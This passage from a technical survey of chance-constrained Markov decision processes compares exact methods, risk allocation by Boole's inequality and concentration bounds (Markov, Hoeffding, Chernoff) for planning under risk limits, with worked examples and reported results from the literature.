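where $U_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single action. Since $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1H\le\ln H+1$, the widths add up to at most $\epsilon\,U_{\max}$. Khonji first removes actions with such a high reward that no feasible policy can include them, so the best total reward is at least $U_{\max}$. In a tree where each action has few possible outcomes, the result is therefore feasible and earns at least $1-\epsilon$ times the best reward. With 10 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, each state needs up to about 3,300 reward levels. If actions can have many outcomes, the division of demands again becomes a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves with further rounding and the same overall guarantee.

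When states are connected, the algorithm treats each connected group as a unit. For each group and combination of reward levels, it keeps the choice with the lowest sum of the states' risks. Khonji only sketches the proof for this case, and the sketch appears to have a gap because it does not account for the process reaching some states more often than others. Suppose one choice gives two states risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.3. The first has the lower sum, but the second is safer if the process nearly always reaches the second state.

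Local transitions are also a strong assumption. For a robot that moves at most one cell along a line at each step, two positions up to 20 cells apart can lead to the same final cell when 10 steps remain. A position may then be connected to 40 others, and this number grows with the horizon. The assumption fits problems that branch like a tree, such as an inspection in which each result leads to a different set of further tests. Khonji reports no experiments.

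### Searching when the states cannot be listed

All these algorithms need a list of the states, which is impossible to make if the state includes everything a vehicle has measured so far. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) considers an underwater vehicle that collects samples and may hit obstacles. Each sample changes the vehicle's map, so the reward and risk of its next move depend on all the earlier samples.

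Ayton and Williams consider missions that fail and end if the system leaves a safe set. They replace the fixed $\delta$ with a risk-bounding function, which gives the highest acceptable probability of failure for each level of expected reward. A higher expected reward permits more risk, but each further unit of reward justifies less additional risk. A constant function gives the usual chance constraint.

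Vulcan avoids the problem of coordinating branches by testing each history separately. If every safe history that the policy can produce passes the test, the whole policy satisfies the risk bound. A simple test for a fixed $\delta$ shows how this can work. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of failure at step $t$, given the history so far, and require

$$\prod_t(1-\rho_t)\ge1-\delta$$

along every safe history. The probability of completing the mission safely is a weighted average of these products, so it is also at least $1-\delta$.

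Such a test is stricter than necessary. A policy with no risk on half the histories and a 20% risk on the other half has an overall risk of 10%, so it meets a limit of $\delta=0.1$ but fails the test. The stricter test loses some reward, but it allows each branch to be judged without knowing the others.

Vulcan uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible histories and spends more effort on those that look promising. When a complete history fails the test, Vulcan deletes that history's last action and continues as if the action did not exist. The user can stop the search at any time and take the best policy found so far. But if the search stops early, Vulcan may have checked some unlikely branches for only part of the horizon, and the risk bound then does not cover their remaining steps.

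On problems small enough to solve exactly, Vulcan lost a few percent of the optimal reward on average. It ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space, and on larger problems it was more than 10 times faster than heuristic search. The largest problem had about $3.5\times10^{13}$ states and took 3 minutes, whereas Ayton and Williams report that earlier dynamic programming methods had handled up to millions of states. The optimal reward for that problem is unknown, so a loss of a few percent there is an extrapolation from the small problems. Vulcan treats every history as distinct, and Ayton and Williams expect it to perform poorly on problems with few states, many loops and a very long horizon.

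Heuristic search also builds the tree of possible events from the starting state, but uses estimates to decide which branches to explore. RAO*, which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams developed for partially observed problems, uses one estimate for future reward and another for future risk. If the reward estimate is never too low, the search can discard branches that could not beat the best policy found so far. It can also discard branches that are certain to exceed the risk limit, provided the risk estimate is never too high. Good estimates let the search avoid building most of the tree, but with poor ones it may have to examine nearly all of it, and the tree grows exponentially with the horizon.

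Khonji describes another search method that uses Lagrange multipliers, returns a feasible policy early, and improves it as time allows. It too slows down as the horizon grows, because it represents every possible history separately.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes a known model and, except in the last row, a list of states that fits in memory.

| Problem | Method | Price |
|---|---|---|
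| safe set, randomising allowed | linear program with a violation flag | none |
| safe set, deterministic policy | 2024 scheme with a violation flag | small loss of reward |
| cost budget with at most a few thousand totals, randomising allowed | linear program with exact totals | none |
| cost budget with large numbers, small overrun acceptable | round costs down, then linear program | cost up to $\epsilon$ over budget |
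| cost budget with large numbers, no overrun acceptable | round costs up, then linear program | reward of the best policy for $B-\epsilon$, or no policy |
| one cost budget, deterministic policy | 2024 scheme with exact or rounded totals | small loss of reward, and an error in cost if rounded |
| a few constraints of different kinds, deterministic policy | 2025 algorithm | overrun in cost and probability, very long running time |
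| too many states to list, safe set | Vulcan or heuristic search | no bound on time or, for Vulcan, on lost reward |

The horizon affects the choice mainly through the grid. For a fixed percentage error, doubling the number of steps doubles the number of totals for each state and step, so the algorithm must handle four times as many combinations of state, step and total. The guarantee assumes the largest possible rounding error for every cost. A designer can therefore start with a coarse grid, simulate the policy with the true costs, and refine the grid only if the overrun is too large. In the knapsack example with weights rounded down, the guarantee allows an overrun of almost 6, but the actual overrun in most runs is 1.

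With two budgets, 50 steps and a permitted error of 1% in each budget, rounding leaves about 25 million pairs of totals for each state. Permitting a 10% error reduces this to about 250,000. With three budgets, a 10% error leaves more than 100 million combinations for each state, so rounding is practical for three or more budgets only if the horizon is short or the permitted error is large.

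## Splitting the risk over time with Boole's inequality

The exact and approximate methods for a limit on whole runs all keep some record of the past, such as a flag, a running total or a risk allowance. A common shortcut avoids this by requiring the violation probabilities of the individual steps to add up to at most $\delta$. The linear program for expected costs can handle this sum using only the original states, and any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one. However, the sum can be many times the true violation probability, and the policy is then far more cautious than necessary.

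### From one probability to a sum

Let $N_F$ be the number of steps that a run spends in the forbidden set $F$. The run violates the safe-set constraint if $N_F$ is at least 1, and the indicator of this event is never larger than $N_F$ itself. Taking expectations gives Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi\big(s_h\in F\text{ for some }h\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}^\pi[N_F]\;=\;\sum_{h}\Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_h\in F)\;=\;\sum_{h}\sum_{s\in F,\,a}q_h(s,a).$$

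The right-hand side is an expected total cost in which every step in $F$ costs 1. Requiring it to be at most $\delta$ adds one constraint to the linear program for a CMDP. The Markov policy read from the solution is feasible, as with any expected-cost limit.

The main early method of this kind comes from Ono, Pavone, Kuwata and Balaram, who published it in *Chance-constrained dynamic programming with application to risk-aware robotic space exploration* (2015), with planetary landing among the examples. As Schmid and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ for each step in $F$. For a problem with rewards, backward induction on the original states then gives

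$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r_h(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[s\in F]+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

and a bisection search finds the smallest penalty that keeps the expected number of forbidden steps within $\delta$.

Boole's inequality can be exact for landing problems. If the only requirement is to touch down on safe ground, a run can violate it at most once, so the sum of the per-step violation probabilities equals the true violation probability. The same is true if a crash ends the run and the model counts it once.

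Boole's inequality does not help with a limit on the final total cost. Exceeding that limit is a single event at the end of the run, so the risk cannot be split over time, and bounding its probability requires other inequalities.

### How much of the allowed risk goes unused

Let $v$ be the true violation probability and $m$ the average number of forbidden steps in the runs that violate. Since the other runs have no forbidden steps,

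$$\mathbb{E}[N_F]=v\,m.$$

A policy that uses the whole limit, so that $\mathbb{E}[N_F]=\delta$, therefore has a true violation probability of $\delta/m$. The following figures are for 100 steps, each with the same violation probability.

| Violations | $m$ | True probability, $\delta=0.05$ | True probability, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| never more than one step per run | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| independent at each step | 1.02 or 1.27 | 0.0488 | 0.394 |
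| ten steps in every violating run | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| all 100 steps in every violating run | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

In the independent case, the entries are $1-0.9995^{100}$ and $1-0.995^{100}$. The unused risk is small at $\delta=0.05$ and considerable at $\delta=0.5$. If each violation lasts ten steps, the sum counts it ten times, and the policy can use only a tenth of the allowed risk.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, analyse the same range of cases. With $N$ constraints, the unused risk is zero if no two violations can happen together and $\frac{N-1}{N}\delta$ if all of them always do. For independent violations they give a loss of order $\delta^2$. To derive it, let $\delta_h$ be the violation probability at step $h$, with $\sum_h\delta_h=\delta$. For any whole number $N_F\ge1$,

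$$N_F-\tfrac12N_F(N_F-1)\le 1,$$

and for $N_F=0$ the left-hand side is 0. It is therefore never larger than the indicator of a violation. The term $\tfrac12N_F(N_F-1)$ counts the pairs of forbidden steps in a run, and under independence a pair $i,j$ has probability $\delta_i\delta_j$. Taking expectations gives

$$v\;\ge\;\delta-\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j\;\ge\;\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2.$$

At $\delta=0.05$ the bound on the loss is 0.00125, and the actual loss in the table is 0.00122. At $\delta=0.01$ the true violation probability is at least 0.995%. (Ono and colleagues put it at about 0.99%, and their printed formula for the probability of failure lacks a "1 −", so it gives the probability of success.)

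They argue that most practical problems are closer to the best case than to the worst. A vehicle cannot hit two separate obstacles at once, and hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually mean hitting it at others. They add that users mostly set limits below 1%, where a loss of order $\delta^2$ is negligible.

This argument depends on how long violations last. In many processes a state in $F$ makes another state in $F$ likely at the next step. A room that is too warm takes time to cool, and a collapsed fish stock may never recover. Random quantities that stay fixed for the whole run have a similar effect. In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023), Lew, Bonalli and Pavone plan for a drone with a payload of uncertain mass. The mass is the same at every step, so if it pushes the drone off course once, it is likely to do so again. A small $\delta$ makes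 the unused risk small in absolute terms, but the policy still uses only the fraction $1/m$ of the risk that the limit allows.

The sum also depends on the time step. A violation that lasts one second counts ten times with steps of 0.1 seconds and a hundred times with steps of 0.01 seconds. At $\delta=0.05$, the sum allows such violations in 0.5% of runs with the longer step and in 0.05% with the shorter one, although the process and the requirement are the same. Lew and colleagues warn that a problem may become infeasible as the time steps get shorter. A designer can detect the effect by simulating the policy and measuring $m$.

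### The price of not remembering

The sum is exact if it counts only the first violation in each run. Let $A_h$ be the event that the process is in $F$ at step $h$ and was not there before. A run has at most one first violation, so these events are disjoint, and together they cover every violating run. Hence

$$v=\sum_h\Pr(A_h),\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_F]-v=\sum_h\Pr\big(s_h\in F\text{ and }s_k\in F\text{ for some }k<h\big).$$

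The excess in Boole's inequality is the expected number of repeat violations. Excluding these repeats requires knowing whether the run has already violated the constraint, which the current state does not generally show. A building that is warm on the fifth day may be warm for the first time or the fifth. The violation flag records this missing information, and Boole's inequality overestimates the risk because it does not use the flag.

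Boole's inequality gives the best possible bound if we know only the violation probability at each step and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Violations at different steps could then all occur in different runs, in which case the probability of at least one violation would equal the sum.

The earlier building example shows how much forgetting can raise the cost. The optimal policy there costs 45 on average, because it gives up cooling for all ten days in 10% of runs. Under Boole's inequality, the expected number of warm days may be at most 0.1. Each warm day saves 5 of the full cost of 50, so the lowest possible average cost is 49.5. One policy that achieves it skips cooling on the first day in 10% of runs and otherwise always cools. This policy has no repeat violations, so the sum equals the true probability of a violation, and it uses the whole risk allowance. It still costs 4.5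 more than the optimum because the sum counts every warm day in a run, while the original constraint ignores all but the first.

Some designers may still prefer the stricter limit because it also caps the average number of warm days, and such a cap is one of the fixes for deliberate violations.

Boole's inequality doesn't save computing time when there is a single safe-set constraint and the list of states fits in memory. In the earlier size comparison, the program with the sum has 800 variables, while the smaller of the exact programs has 640. Schmid and colleagues find their exact recursion slightly faster than the one based on the sum.

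The shortcut is useful when the exact program would need a large record of the past. With 20 forbidden regions that each have their own limit, the exact program may need about a million copies of each state, while Boole's inequality adds only 20 constraints to the original program. The shortcut is also useful when the state is continuous and has too many dimensions for a grid, and engineers have developed it furthest in that setting.

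### Fixed and optimised risk allocation

A designer can also split the limit explicitly, by setting a limit $\delta_h$ for each step such that

$$\Pr(s_h\in F)\le\delta_h,\qquad\sum_h\delta_h\le\delta.$$

Splitting $\delta$ into per-step limits $\delta_h$ is called risk allocation. A fixed allocation sets the $\delta_h$ in advance, usually to $\delta/H$ each, while an optimised one chooses them together with the policy. The linear program already optimises the allocation, because it limits only the sum of the per-step risks and so lets each step use any share of $\delta$. Setting a separate limit of $\delta/H$ for each step would only remove feasible policies.

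In continuous problems the allocation has to be explicit, because each $\delta_h$ determines a safety margin. Ono and colleagues consider vehicles with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The probability of staying inside a region for the whole run is an integral over many dimensions with no closed form. Boole's inequality breaks it up into separate conditions, each of which involves one boundary at one step and so only a one-dimensional normal distribution. If the distance to a boundary has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the vehicle crosses it with probability at most $\delta_i$ exactly when the planned path keeps a margin of

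$$\sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_i),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\delta_i$ up to 1/2 the margin is a convex function of $\delta_i$. If the allowed region and the cost are convex as well, one convex program can find the best path and the best allocation together. Obstacles make the region non-convex, and the planner then searches over the possible ways around them by branch and bound, a method that discards groups of options that cannot contain the best one.

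Ono and colleagues illustrate the benefit of an uneven split with a racing car that may hit the wall with probability at most 0.1%. Driving closer to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight. Suppose the risk is split among ten points along the wall, one of them at a corner. An equal split gives each point a risk of 0.01% and a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. Allocating 0.091% to the corner and 0.001% to each of the other nine points keeps the total at 0.1%. The margin at the corner falls to 3.12 standard deviations, while the others grow to 4.26, which adds little or no time.

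These margins also explain why a conservative bound is often tolerable at very small risks. If the sum overstates the risk tenfold, the driver keeps the margin for a 0.01% risk when the margin for 0.1% would be enough. For a single point, this means 3.72 standard deviations instead of 3.09, or about 20% more. Whether the extra margin is acceptable depends on how narrow the track is.

### Reallocating the risk online

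The best risk allocation changes as a vehicle moves, since a wall that is far away now may be close in ten steps. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) therefore use model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step. Each plan covers the next ten steps and includes a risk allocation and a feedback law, which is a rule for correcting deviations from the planned path.

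Optimising the feedback law and the risk allocation together is difficult because the margin is a product. The feedback law determines how far disturbances spread, and hence $\sigma_i$, while the allocation determines $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_i)$. Their product is not convex, even for small risks. Barbosa and Löfberg restrict the choice to 125 feedback laws computed in advance and select one with binary variables. They then rewrite the product in three alternative ways and approximate the functions involved by convex or concave ones that solvers can handle. The approximations are conservative, more so for larger risks.

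They test the controller on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target within a bounded area, with a total risk of at most 15% for the constraints whose risk allocation is free. Without an obstacle, the fastest of the three versions takes 0.31 seconds per plan on average, compared with 1.40 seconds for solving a separate problem for each feedback law. With an obstacle, it takes 0.35 seconds instead of 224, while the other two versions take 4.9 and 9.2 seconds. The model appears to use time steps of 0.1 seconds, so even the fastest version is too slow to compute a new plan at every step.

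The paper does not compare costs with those of a fixed allocation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The guarantee also covers only the next ten steps rather than the whole drive, and every new plan starts with a new risk allowance of 15%. To limit risk over the whole drive, the controller would have to subtract the risk it has already taken, which again requires remembering something about the past.

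### Comparison with the exact policy

Schmid and colleagues compare the 2015 method with their own exact method on a unicycle that moves at constant speed under random disturbances. The cost at each step is the squared distance from the origin. A grid of 50 × 50 positions and eight directions makes both recursions computable. Because both methods use this same model, differences in cost come from how they treat risk.

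In one test they tune both penalties until each policy has a true safety probability of 90%. They measure this probability with the exact recursion, so the comparison reflects the difference between the policies and leaves out the error that Boole's inequality makes in estimating risk. The Boole-based policy has an average cost of 7,580, which is 4.4% more than the exact policy's 7,260. After entering the restricted area, the Boole-based policy leaves as fast as possible because it incurs a penalty at every step there, whereas the exact policy drives on through it.

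Another test puts the restricted area in the middle of the map, where the cost is lowest. For a required safety probability of 10%, the results are:

| Recursion that chooses the policy | Method that evaluates its safety | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boole | Boole | 4,113 |
| Boole | exact | 3,330 |
| exact | exact | 1,522 |

Evaluating safety exactly closes 783 of the gap of 2,591, or about 30%. The other 70% comes from the choice of policy. A designer who keeps the Boole-based recursion but loosens the limit until the true violation probability reaches $\delta$ would therefore close less than a third of the gap in this example. Loosening the limit is still worth trying when the process is too large for the exact recursion, because simulation can estimate the true probability.

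A safety requirement of 10% is unusually low, but the gap is also large at 60%, where the 2015 method's policy costs 5,822 and the exact method's costs 4,122. The exact method guarantees a safety probability of 60% at roughly the same cost as the 2015 method guarantees 10%. Schmid and colleagues find that the gap narrows as the requirement rises. It closes completely only if some policy is safe with certainty.

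Otherwise a gap can remain no matter how large the penalty is. In an example from the same paper, one policy becomes unsafe with probability 0.1 early on and then stays unsafe for three steps. Another has the same cost and becomes unsafe with probability 0.2, but only at the last step. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so the Boole-based recursion selects the less safe policy for every $\lambda>0$. If the required safety probability is 85%, the recursion finds no feasible policy, although the first one is safe in 90% of runs.

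The earlier fishery model, with 100 steps and a required safety probability of 75%, shows both kinds of loss over a longer horizon. Boole's inequality makes the problem infeasible. It limits the expected number of steps below the minimum stock to 0.25, so collapses that last 50 steps could happen in at most 0.5% of runs. Schmid and colleagues instead tune the Boole-based recursion to a true safety probability of 75%, which gives a catch of 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the exact policy.

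The Boole-based formulation also creates a perverse incentive here. An early collapse incurs a penalty at every remaining step, but a collapse at the last step incurs only one. The resulting policy therefore protects the stock for most of the horizon and then overfishes at the end. Penalizing every forbidden step changes when a policy stops avoiding forbidden states, but does not guarantee that it will avoid them throughout.

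### Independent comparisons in control and trajectory optimisation

*An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) compares an optimised Boole allocation with its own conservative bound on the same model. This bound splits the noise into independent components and limits each one, so that it can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. The test system is two masses joined by a spring and a damper. Neither position may exceed zero at any of 20 time steps, which makes 40 constraints. The cost is lowest close to that limit. The table gives the cost and the share of 10,000 simulated runs that met every constraint.

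| Required probability | Boole: runs within limits | Boole: cost | Alternative: runs within limits | Alternative: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.8% | 729.7 | 77.4% | 597.7 |
| 80% | 97.8% | 788.4 | 91.1% | 695.9 |

The Boole-based plan costs 22% more than the alternative at the lower requirement and 13% more at the higher one. The alternative is also conservative, so the loss compared with the true optimum is even larger. If the Boole-based plans use their full limits, $m$ is $0.4/0.0423\approx9.5$ in the first row and $0.2/0.0218\approx9.2$ in the second. A run that breaks any constraint therefore breaks about nine of the 40 on average. This is far more than if violations were independent, and close to the case where they last ten steps.

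The better bound takes more computation because it leads to a non-convex program, whereas the Boole-based program is convex under common conditions. In a second example, which controls the pitch of an aircraft, the program with the better bound took 4.9 seconds to solve on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for the Boole-based one.

Lew and colleagues report a less one-sided result for a drone that must fly past three obstacles of uncertain shape. Their method uses 50 random samples and limits an average over the worst outcomes. This limit also guarantees that the chance constraint holds if the samples are representative. The Boole-based method they compare it with optimises its risk allocation but also approximates the drone's position by a normal distribution, so Boole's inequality is not the only reason that method is conservative.

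| Allowed collision probability | Boole-based: collisions | Boole-based: cost | Sample-based: collisions | Sample-based: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 69.9 | 2.1% | 76.6 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 61.8 | 5.6% | 54.0 |
| 20% | 3.9% | 54.5 | 8.4% | 48.3 |
| 30% | 6.0% | 50.7 | 11.7% | 46.0 |

When the allowed risk is 10% or more, the Boole-based plan has a 10% to 14% higher cost than the sample-based plan. At 5%, it has a lower cost and is also safer. A method that accounts for correlations over time can therefore still produce a plan with a higher cost than Boole's inequality does, if the method is conservative in another way.

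## Bounding the total cost: Markov, Hoeffding, Chernoff and tail averages

Boole's inequality does not help with a cost budget, so the usual conservative replacements for this constraint work with the distribution of the total cost. Each limits a quantity that is easier to handle than the violation probability, such as the mean, tightly enough to guarantee the original constraint. Replacements that use more information about the cost sacrifice less reward, but those that sacrifice the least generally need the running total cost in the state, which an approximation should avoid.

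### Markov's inequality: the mean alone

Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, and suppose that costs are never negative. The ratio $C/B$ is then at least 1 whenever $C \ge B$ and at least 0 otherwise, so it is never smaller than the indicator of a violation. Taking expectations gives Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C > B)\;\le\;\Pr(C\ge B)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{B}.$$

Requiring $\mathbb{E}[C]\le\delta B$ therefore guarantees the chance constraint. This requirement is an ordinary expected-cost limit, so the linear program for a CMDP solves the resulting problem on the original states. The guarantee holds however the costs at different steps depend on one another.

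At $\delta = 0.05$, Markov's inequality limits the average cost to a twentieth of the budget. Khonji mentions Markov's and Hoeffding's inequalities as earlier ways to simplify chance-constrained MDPs, and warns that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. A one-step example shows this for Markov's inequality. Suppose one action earns 1 and always costs exactly the budget $B$, while the other earns and costs nothing. The first action never exceeds the budget, but a policy that meets Markov's limit can choose it with probability at most $\delta$. The best such policy earns an average of 0.05 instead of 1 at $\delta = 0.05$, and a thousandth of the optimum at $\delta = 0.001$.

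### Hoeffding's inequality: a margin below the budget

Now suppose that the cost $X_h$ at step $h$ lies between 0 and $\bar c_h$, and that the costs at different steps are independent. For any $\theta>0$, applying Markov's inequality to $e^{\theta C}$ gives

$$\Pr(C\ge B)\;\le\;e^{-\theta B}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big].$$

Under independence, the expectation on the right is a product with one factor per step. Hoeffding bounded each factor using only the mean and the range:

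$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(X_h-\mathbb{E}X_h)}\big]\le e^{\theta^2\bar c_h^2/8}.$$

This holds because the second derivative of the logarithm of the left-hand side is the variance of a variable confined to an interval of length $\bar c_h$, and such a variance is at most $\bar c_h^2/4$. Multiplying the factors and choosing the best $\theta$, which is $4t/\sum_h\bar c_h^2$, gives

$$\Pr\big(C\ge\mathbb{E}[C]+t\big)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_h\bar c_h^2}\Big).$$

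Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ turns the chance constraint into

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\;\le\;B-\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta\,\sum_h\bar c_h^2}.$$

This is also an expected-cost limit, with a safety margin subtracted from the budget. If all steps have the same maximum cost, the margin grows only with the square root of the horizon. It also grows slowly as $\delta$ falls. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the margin by 52%, while Markov's limit becomes fifty times smaller.

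### The Chernoff bound: the expected exponential

The Chernoff bound keeps the expected exponential itself instead of Hoeffding's estimate of it. A policy satisfies the chance constraint if

$$\min_{\theta>0}\;e^{-\theta B}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big]\le\delta.$$

This requires more information, because the mean and the range do not determine the expected exponential, but the resulting bound reflects how rarely high costs occur.

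### Four budgets for one policy

Consider a policy with 100 independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the average total cost is 5. With $\delta=0.05$, each method gives a different smallest budget $B$ that can be certified. Because the costs are whole numbers, a total that exceeds a whole-number budget $B$ must be at least $B+1$, and all the bounds can be applied at $B+1$ instead of $B$.

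- Markov's inequality requires $5/(B+1)\le0.05$, so the smallest budget is 99.
- Hoeffding's inequality requires $B+1\ge5+\sqrt{50\ln20}\approx17.24$, so the smallest budget is 17.
- For the Chernoff bound, the expected exponential is $(0.95+0.05\,e^\theta)^{100}$. With the best $\theta$, the bound is 5.7% for a total of at least 11 and 2.3% for a total of at least 12, so the smallest budget is 11.
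- The exact binomial distribution gives a total above 8 in 6.3% of runs and above 9 in 2.8%, so the smallest budget is 9.

To see how much reward these gaps lose, suppose the budget is 9. At each of the 100 steps, a risky action always earns 1 and has a 0.05 probability of costing 1, while a safe action earns and costs nothing. The decision-maker chooses the number of risky actions in advance, so the last column also gives the total reward.

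| Method | Information used | Smallest budget for 100 risky actions | Bound on the probability of exceeding 9 | Risky actions allowed with a budget of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | full distribution | 9 | 2.8% | 100 |
| Chernoff | expected exponential | 11 | 12.7% | 85 |
| Hoeffding | mean and range | 17 | 60.7% | 41 |
| Markov | mean | 99 | 50.0% | 10 |

Using the Chernoff bound loses 15% of the reward, using Hoeffding's inequality loses 59%, and using Markov's loses 90%. Nine risky actions can never exceed the budget, so even a planner that ignored probabilities could take nine, and Markov's inequality allows only ten.

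Hoeffding's figure of 41 is also optimistic for a planner who uses a linear program, because its margin counts only the steps with a risky action. The planner has to set the margin before solving for the policy, so it must cover all 100 steps. The margin is then 12.2, which is more than the whole budget, so the program has no feasible solution, even though a policy that never takes a risk has zero cost.

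For a budget of 9, Hoeffding's bound is even weaker than Markov's. It allows for a variance of 1/4 at each step, as for a fair coin flip, but the true variance is 0.0475. The bound therefore works poorly when costs are rare and large relative to their average.

### When steps depend on one another

In an MDP, the costs along a trajectory are usually dependent because the state carries over from step to step. Hoeffding's inequality in the form above requires independent costs, so it no longer applies. Markov's inequality still holds, and so does the Chernoff bound, provided the expected exponential is computed for the actual process and not as a product that treats the steps as independent.

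Suppose that 90% of runs cost nothing, while in the other 10% each step costs 1 with probability 1/2. Each step still has a 5% chance of costing 1, and the average total is still 5. The formula for independent steps would again certify a budget of 17, but nearly all the bad runs exceed it, so the true violation probability is about 10%. For a budget of 39, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2 in 100 billion on the violation probability, but the true probability is 9.8%.

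Martingale versions of Hoeffding's inequality allow dependence. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The expected total cost given the history so far is a martingale. If each new observation can move it only within a range of width $d_h$, Hoeffding's inequality holds with $d_h$ in place of $\bar c_h$. This width must include the observation's effect on all later costs. In the example, learning whether the run is bad moves the expected total to 0 or 50, a width of 50, and each of the 100 steps then has a width of at most 1. The sum of the squared widths is 2,600 instead of 100.

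Another version compares each cost with its expected value given the past. If that expected value is at most $m_h$ after every possible history, then

$$\Pr\Big(C\ge\sum_h m_h+t\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_h\bar c_h^2}\Big).$$

Here $m_h=0.5$, because that is the expected cost of a step in a bad run. A limit on the average cost over all runs does not guarantee this condition, so the planner has to enforce it in every state the process can reach.

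| Method | Smallest budget certified when 10% of runs are bad |
|---|---|
| exact | 50 |
| Chernoff, with the true expected exponential | 55 |
| Hoeffding, with a limit on each conditional mean | 62 |
| Hoeffding, with the changes in the expected total | 67 |
| Markov | 99 |

### Many agents with a shared limit

Independence is often more plausible between agents than between steps. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, survey problems in which agents are independent except that they share a resource. For example, electric vehicles and heat pumps may draw on one power line, or an advertiser may divide one budget among many internet users. If the agents cannot communicate reliably while operating, they need policies that respect the shared limit without further coordination.

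De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose. Each agent $i$ has its own MDP and uses between 0 and $\bar c_i$ units of the resource at a time. The planner computes all the policies together, but the agents then carry them out separately, so the amounts they use at any given time are independent. For a limit $L$ and an allowed violation probability $\alpha$, the planner requires the expected total use to stay below

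$$L^*=L-\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\alpha\,\sum_i\bar c_i^2}.$$

The printed theorem omits the squares on the maximum amounts, which is an error unless every maximum is 1. For example, changing the units from kilowatts to watts multiplies the limit by 1,000 but the printed margin by only about 32, when both should change by the same factor.

The linear program for this problem contains the occupancy measures of all the agents, linked only by the resource limits. For larger problems, de Nijs and colleagues use column generation, which keeps a small set of deterministic policies for each agent and finds the best random mixture of them. It then uses the dual values of the resource limits to compute further policies, and repeats until no new policy improves the result. Each agent must draw its policy separately, since a shared random draw would make the agents dependent.

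As the number of agents grows, the margin becomes a smaller share of the maximum total use. If each agent uses at most one unit and $\alpha=0.05$, four agents need a margin of 2.4 units, or 61% of the maximum. For 256 agents, the margin is 19.6 units, or 8%. Consistent with this, De Nijs and colleagues find that the loss of value shrinks with more agents.

The guarantee applies to each limit separately. With 24 hourly limits, the probability of at least one violation during the day could be as high as $24\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0.05/24$ keeps that probability to at most 5% by Boole's inequality, but makes the margin 44% larger than it is at $\alpha=0.05$.

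The method also covers a budget for the whole horizon. The agents' total costs are still independent, but each agent's total can be as large as its maximum use per step multiplied by the number of steps. For 1,000 agents that each use at most one unit per step over 50 steps, the margin is 1,935 units. Assuming that the steps are also independent would reduce the margin to 274 units, but that assumption is unjustified if an agent's use at one step affects its later use.

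### What the margin loses and simulation recovers

Because Hoeffding's margin is often much too large, de Nijs and colleagues relax it step by step. They start from the reduced limit $L^*$, compute policies and simulate them. From the simulated distribution of resource use, they estimate how far the reduced limit could rise before a share $\alpha$ of runs exceeded the true limit. They then raise the reduced limit part of the way and repeat.

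Their printed update adds the current limit to the estimated limit and divides the sum by a constant $\beta$, which they set between 3 and 100. With a current limit of 90, an estimate of 96 and $\beta=3$, this would give 62, although they state that the limit never falls. Moving the current limit a fraction $1/\beta$ of the way to the estimate, from 90 to 92 in this example, would fit their description.

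They test the method on four problems and measure violation rates in 500,000 simulated runs. In one problem, an artificial lottery, each of $n$ agents has a small chance of winning and one agent wins on average, but only one prize can be claimed. A limit on expected use lets every winner claim the prize, so with many agents about 26% of runs have two or more claims. Hoeffding's margin exceeds the limit of one prize for any number of agents, and the resulting policies have a low value. Reserving the prize for one agent in advance never breaks the limit, but the value falls in proportion to $1/n$. The relaxed method keeps its value roughly constant as agents are added, with a stable violation rate.

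In the second problem, heaters share a power supply. With Hoeffding's margin and an allowed violation rate of 5%, the measured rate is about a tenth of that. The relaxed method achieves a higher value even though its allowed rate is only 0.5%. In the third problem, Mars rovers share a limited set of tools. With enough rovers, the relaxed method achieves about the same value as limiting expected use, and its violation rate is about a hundred times lower.

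The largest test allocates an advertising budget among 1,000 users over 50 steps. With a limit only on expected spending, the total exceeds the budget in about half of runs. Hoeffding's margin is again very conservative, because an agent's highest possible spending is far above its average. Relaxing the margin to allow violations in 5% or 10% of runs gives a value only slightly below that of the solution that limits only expected spending. Column generation solves the problem in less than a second with or without Hoeffding's margin, but relaxing the margin requires further rounds of planning and simulation.

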